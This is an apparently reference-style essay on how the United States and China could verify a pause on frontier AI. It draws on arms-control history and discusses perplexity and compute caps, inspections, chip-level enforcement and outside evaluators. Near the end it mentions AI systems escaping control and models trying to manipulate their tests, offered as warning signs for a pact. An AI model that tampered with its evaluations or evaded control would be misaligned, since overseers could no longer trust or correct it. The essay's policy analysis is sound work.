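**Iraq, 1991–2003.** Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Iraqi officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded.

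In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could track a battleship during the years it took to build. They never limited aircraft or armies. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so limiting aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its military stocks were.

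During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites had improved. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty allowed narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet plant that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

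The Iraqi case is the most persuasive because the recordings show what the leaders feared. It also shows how a refusal can mislead, since a state with nothing to hide about weapons may have other secrets. The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off could matter in all three without being the main reason the races lasted. Other scholars stress domestic politics, or a belief that superiority is worth paying for. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks would have less to object to if states could accept thorough monitoring, which is plausible but hard to test.

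### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, data centres resemble 1930s aircraft factories more than they do battleships. The buildings are large and visible, but the same chips can run existing models or train new ones, so monitors need to see some of what happens inside.

Inspecting a frontier data centre could expose valuable secrets. The site may hold the numbers that make up a trained model, the code that trained it, and work for intelligence agencies or the armed forces. An inspector who copied the methods would help their own country to race. Leaks would mainly hurt the leader, because in Gan's model the follower makes most of its early progress by absorbing what the leader knows. They would also shorten the leader's response window, so inspections meant to secure the pause could undermine it. Details of power supplies and cooling could also help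 an enemy plan an attack.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. These conditions partly hold in the United States but hardly in China, so Beijing may see more danger in inspections. But American companies' commercial secrets are also the capability that a pause is meant to control, unlike those of most Cold War factories.

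At declared sites, power meters could reduce the problem much as the INF sensor did, since they detect training without revealing the model or the method. Hidden sites are harder to rule out because inspectors might need access to military bases and intelligence facilities, the kind of access Washington proposed and then rejected for itself in the 1980s. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran closely monitored civilian nuclear plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. A pause with the same gap would be weakest against cheating at hidden sites, which is already the hardest kind to detect.

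### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases show that rivals can restrain themselves without common knowledge. The superpowers doubted each other's honesty, misread each other's construction work and argued over definitions, yet largely kept to the nuclear limits for long periods.

These cases do not show how often such agreements would work, because governments sign the ones they expect to be able to keep. SALT limited launchers that satellites could count, and the interwar treaties limited ships that spies could see. An estimate of the success rate should also count the failed attempts to limit armies, aircraft and missiles. Some apparent compliance may also be undetected cheating, as it was for years with biological weapons.

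The governments also had motives for arms control that the simple pause game leaves out. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration negotiated the ABM Treaty partly to make war less likely and partly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world affairs. The United States and China might gain similar side benefits from a pause, such as keeping other countries from catching up, but they have never had a bilateral arms treaty with inspections. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on the two countries' past cooperation and concludes that arrangements both could accept still need research, testing, and talks with officials and companies.

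The largest difference between these cases and an AI pause is speed. The Soviets had been building the Krasnoyarsk radar for about four years when American intelligence found it, and they took another six to admit that it broke the treaty. The question about the unfamiliar silos stayed open for more than three years. In Gan's main example, a secret AI programme needs at most 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. A commission as slow as the one in Geneva would usually resolve a doubt only after the secret programme had caught up.

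## Which institutions could give states enough shared confidence?

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. China could fail to pause by rejecting the limit, interpreting it differently, breaking it in secret or abandoning it later. Each institution proposed so far addresses only some of these problems, so a pause would probably need several institutions.

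### A clear limit and a shared yardstick

Two governments can agree that a limit has held only if they measure it in the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its "loss" is the average of −ln pᵢ over the whole test, and:

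perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as measured by perplexity. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty for breaking a limit.

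Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Perplexity leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A cap on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

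OpenAI's figures support Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, despite being almost three years apart. A cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the company's progress up to late 2025. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that the capability of open-weight models at a fixed perplexity rises about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier. If that holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perfectly kept cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and a government could comply fully and still fall behind its rival.

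Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies cut text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln pᵢ adds up to 30 for both. If one company cuts the passage into 25 pieces and the other into 20, the losses are 1.2 and 1.5 and the perplexities are 3.3 and 4.5. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but companies could still manipulate their scores deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test a tiny probability, so its score would make it look less capable than it is. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other proposals, and could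 be part of a larger agreement.

Computation is the main alternative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted computation. Inspectors can estimate computation by counting chips, without testing a model, but it is a poorer guide to capability because better methods can produce more capable models with the same chips. For that reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under a fixed computation limit. A treaty could cap computation and treat an unexplained fall in perplexity as a reason to ask questions.

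### A joint technical body

Governments also need to trust the readings. A joint technical body could run the tests itself, using text that no developer had seen, and release its findings to all parties at once on dates fixed in advance. Each government would know when the others had received the same report. Fixed dates would make it hard to hide an awkward finding, because everyone would notice a missing report.

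However, a cheat could time its project to become decisive just before a report was due. The last useful report would then have appeared one full interval earlier, shortening the response window by that interval. The table applies this to the first day of Gan's main example, with a 12-month window and the most monitoring both countries would pay for. The figures are this reference's own calculations.

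| How often the body releases findings | Detection chance | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 49% | 36% |
| Every month | 46% | 42% |
| Every three months | 39% | 59% |
| Every six months | 28% | No pause possible |

Quarterly reports would already raise the required confidence above one half. The body should therefore still report routine results on fixed dates but send urgent findings to every party immediately, perhaps through the new US–China incident channel.

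It would also need suitable partners in each capital. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese official bodies with a stake in AI safety, including the internet regulator and the army, but finds that China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It predicts a layered set of arrangements, including channels between expert bodies, rather than a single arms control treaty, and says these will take at least one to two years to emerge.

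According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Shared confidence does not require that much power. A body that could only take measurements and publish them would give both governments the same evidence, and they would have less reason to fear it. It would still fail if a government refused it access, or if the two governments drew opposite conclusions from the same finding.

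### Declarations and inspections

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers a pact in which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors watch it. Scher and colleagues go much further, with an agreement that would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites until chips could report their own use securely.

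If states must declare their facilities, an inspector can prove a breach by finding an undeclared one, without having to show what it was for. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though both could see it. Under the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, an undeclared cluster of 17 chips would be a breach regardless of its use.

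The chip limit also helps with enforcement. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, by this reference's calculation a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²². One small cluster would therefore struggle to complete a banned run, but it could secretly complete many runs that require approval. A cheat could also link several clusters, and the earlier evidence on research showed that many new methods need fewer than eight chips to develop. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which is much harder to inspect than hardware.

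A declaration has little value if nobody can check it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that laws and initiatives in the EU, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, and concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a draft scheme by the researcher Cankaya that would let adversaries check what happens inside a data centre, and compares the scheme to nuclear arms control with the Russians.

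Even a workable scheme might not attract both governments. According to War on the Rocks, they are likely to want mutual warning if both plan to keep developing AI, neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A government that expects a permanent advantage from being first has a reason to refuse.

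### Bringing the promises into force together

When AI companies pledged in 2026 to pause if others did, they could all keep their pledges without any of them pausing. A treaty can avoid this by taking effect only once every state it names has ratified it. A state that ratifies early gives up nothing while it waits. In the running example, it keeps the 1.0 payoff from a mutual race instead of getting the lower payoff from pausing alone.

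The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) used this method successfully. To take effect, it required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states. It opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force 20 months later. It could take effect without China and France, which also had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot come into force until 44 named states, including every country with nuclear weapons, ratify it, and it never has. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China signed but has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States and China, the two governments most important to an AI pause, are thus among the states whose ratification is still missing.

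The more named states that must ratify a treaty, the less likely it is to take effect. If each state is 95 per cent likely to ratify and they decide independently, all of them ratify 86 per cent of the time when the list has three states, but only 10 per cent of the time when it has 44. The NPT also had an easier task, because its three named states could keep their nuclear weapons. The test ban still created a norm. In the 25 years after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear explosives.

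The smallest useful group for a pause is the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries could therefore start together and use that time to recruit others.

A 20-month wait would be dangerous in an AI treaty, because both countries would want to finish their largest training runs before the limits applied. A standstill starting at signing would prevent that, but each government would have to trust the other before the treaty bound either of them. Entry into force also shows only that both states have accepted the obligation, and leaves their compliance as uncertain as before.

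### Review dates and exit terms

A government may refuse to join a pause because it fears being trapped if a country outside the agreement catches up or the danger turns out to be small. An exit clause addresses that fear. It can also discourage cheating if a departing state must give notice and keep complying for a while, which lets its rival prepare to restart on the same day. In the running example, an open departure leads to a mutual race worth 1.0, while staying is worth 2.5, so a state that only wants an advantage gains nothing by leaving openly.

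Finke's paper, which assumes a computation limit signed by China and the members of NATO, recommends these terms:

- The agreement runs for five years. During that time a new organisation proposes conditions for loosening the limits.
- If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A state may withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

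The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, and members would need to be free to respond by the time the new data centre was finished. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

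A notice period offers little protection against a state that has already cheated. The state could run a secret project for months, announce its withdrawal when the project was nearly ready, and take the final step legally. Withdrawals also cause disputes. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and left in 2003, but many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

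The length of the term is a bigger problem. In Gan's main example, a pause can hold for only 18.9 months, and with equal response windows it stops being risk-dominant around month 7. A review after five years would come far too late to adjust the monitoring. The parties could instead review chip stocks and monitoring every six months and decide the whole agreement's future less often. A known end date is also risky, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race. Under Finke's terms, a state that wanted the agreement to lapse could reject the new conditions or an extension.

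The parties would also need to agree on when AI had become safe enough for development to resume. None of the treaties Finke surveyed lists conditions for ending it once it has succeeded. A period without AI accidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and somebody who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident. A council of experts would judge safety more accurately, but governments might weigh the risks differently. Finke therefore leaves the conditions to the new organisation, much as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer left specific measures to later agreements. Unlike that convention, the AI agreement would impose limits from the start.

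### Chips that enforce the limit

A government would need less confidence in its rival's intentions if the rival's chips could not carry out a forbidden training run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it does next. A sealed enclosure would protect this processor and disable it if anyone tampered with it.

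Neither country would trust a design made entirely by the other. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that the two countries could design the parts together and justify every choice, or each could make its own version of the security processor. Every chip would then contain both versions and lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in the American processor would be useless unless the Chinese one had the same flaw. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the chip, as long as they did not think the blocs were colluding.

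Inspectors would still have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart and examine about one finished device in every thousand. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. With 100 such chips, the chance would be only about 10 per cent. Sampling at this rate suits a limit on large training runs, because a cheat would need many chips. It does little to stop theft, because a single compromised chip might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

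The related mathematical theory is called program equilibrium. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once, if each submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. Consider this rule:

*If the other program is identical to this one, pause. Otherwise, race.*

With no chance of detection, the running example is a prisoner's dilemma. If both states submit this program, each gets 2.5. A state that submits anything else causes its rival to race, so it gets at most 1.0. Neither can gain by switching, so the pause is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both states to submit a program that always races.

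Cooperation that requires identical programs is fragile, since one different character would start a race. In 2019 the researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program. With a small probability, it cooperates whatever the other program does. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. Two programs written differently can then cooperate, and the small chance of unconditional cooperation prevents an endless chain of simulations.

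In both cases, the program a state reads has to be the one its rival will run. Suppose a state shows the pausing program but secretly installs one that races. It gets 1.0 if its rival discovers the switch in advance and 3.2 if not. Breaking a pause in Gan's game has the same payoffs, so the chance of discovery must again be above about 32 per cent to deter the switch.

Program equilibrium therefore still requires verification, but the check happens before anyone acts. A government that can inspect the chips first does not have to find a secret project and restart its own programme in time.

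Finke describes a version in which the members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any member can stop development by withholding its key. This would solve much of the enforcement problem at sites that used the system, but not at sites full of older chips. Judging by the estimates for chip meters, the system would also take years to build and spread, so it could be more useful for a later agreement than for a pause that began soon.

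### Outside witnesses

Other countries could help settle conflicting reports by supplying inspectors or hosting the joint technical body. They could fail if they depended heavily on one of the two states for trade or defence, or if neither state gave them access to its most sensitive sites.

Companies have begun to invite the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, these evaluators would come from several organisations, check safety practices and report incidents. They would also monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Rival companies could also check each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed that year to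 stress-test each other's public models.

Embedded evaluators can detect things that satellites and power meters cannot, including research that uses few chips. But a Chinese official might suspect that American evaluators would keep an American secret. Suppose evaluators notice 80 per cent of secret advances and have a 50 per cent chance of telling the rival government about each one they notice. The rival then has a 40 per cent chance of learning about a secret advance, and if both countries' evaluators behave the same way, the running example requires 57 per cent confidence. If the chance of telling the rival were 75 per cent, the requirement would fall to 21 per cent. Evaluators from neutral countries, with a guaranteed right to publish, could therefore help much more than equally skilled evaluators whose contracts let the company or its government silence them.

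### What both governments might accept

Twelve researchers, including several from Chinese institutions, addressed this question on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Shih and colleagues recommend turning broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check, such as "this data centre has trained no model above the limit" rather than "we are developing AI responsibly". They discuss three complementary approaches to checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways for the two countries to develop tools that both trust. A government that had helped to build the tools would have less reason to suspect a hidden flaw in them. But agreement among researchers is only weak evidence of what the two governments would accept.

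Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact does not need trust. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, thinks the two countries are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military AI. But both would lose if an AI system escaped control or helped someone build a biological weapon. Wagman therefore proposes that they agree in advance to slow or stop specified kinds of development when agreed warning signs appear, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI or growing attempts by models to manipulate their tests. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice.

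With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the running example requires only 7 per cent confidence that the rival will comply. Two hostile governments could plausibly have that much, so a pact does not require goodwill. Waiting for warning signs is risky because most of them would appear first inside companies, where the rival government could not see them, and by then a pause might be harder to verify.

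### Enforcement, power and lost benefits

Critics can object that nobody can punish the United States or China. Both have a veto in the UN Security Council, and Finke assumes that without shared control of chips, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. The reply is that no world police force is necessary as long as each party's threat to resume development is believable. Scher and colleagues rely on the two powers to jointly bring in other countries by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening economic sanctions. This could work against a smaller country, but it would not restrain the United States or China.

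An institution strong enough to stop dangerous AI might also abuse its power. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement, and the council could add others later. They argue that a small council can respond faster. They admit that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian control, but think the present course creates more. Other countries may not accept two governments deciding how much AI the world can have. As safeguards, the body that measures compliance could be separate from the one that can order a halt, and any power to lock chips could expire unless several blocs renewed it. But either safeguard would make it easier for one party to block a necessary response.

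A pause would also delay medical and scientific advances, and Scher and colleagues think the one they propose might last for decades. They argue that people could keep using today's AI, and that a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which many experts consider realistic, would justify the sacrifice. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller has good reason to disagree.

The benefits that states give up by pausing also affect whether a pause can hold. In the running example with a 50 per cent chance of detection, each state loses 0.2 by pausing. If it lost 0.4, the required confidence would rise from 33 to 60 per cent, by this reference's own calculation. Rules that protect existing uses of AI, and let the parties loosen the limits as safety improves, reduce this loss and so make a pause easier to keep.

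### How the designs compare

| Design | Doubt it reduces | How it works | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared yardstick | What counts as a breach | All parties apply the same measure | Developers gain capability that the measure misses |
| Joint technical body | What the rival knows | All parties receive the same findings at once | Reports come too late, or governments read them differently |
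| Declarations and inspections | Whether the rival is cheating | Any large undeclared stock of chips is a breach | Small projects stay hidden, or inspectors learn too many secrets |
| Entry into force together | Whether a state will be bound alone | Nobody is bound until the named states ratify | One holdout blocks the treaty, or states race while they wait |
| Review and exit terms | Whether a state will be trapped | States review the limits and give notice before leaving | A cheat gives notice late, or the agreement lapses |
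| Chips that enforce limits | What the rival intends | Chips block forbidden training | Older or compromised chips escape control |
| Outside witnesses | Whose account is true | Neutral states and embedded evaluators report what they see | Witnesses lack access, independence or the right to publish |
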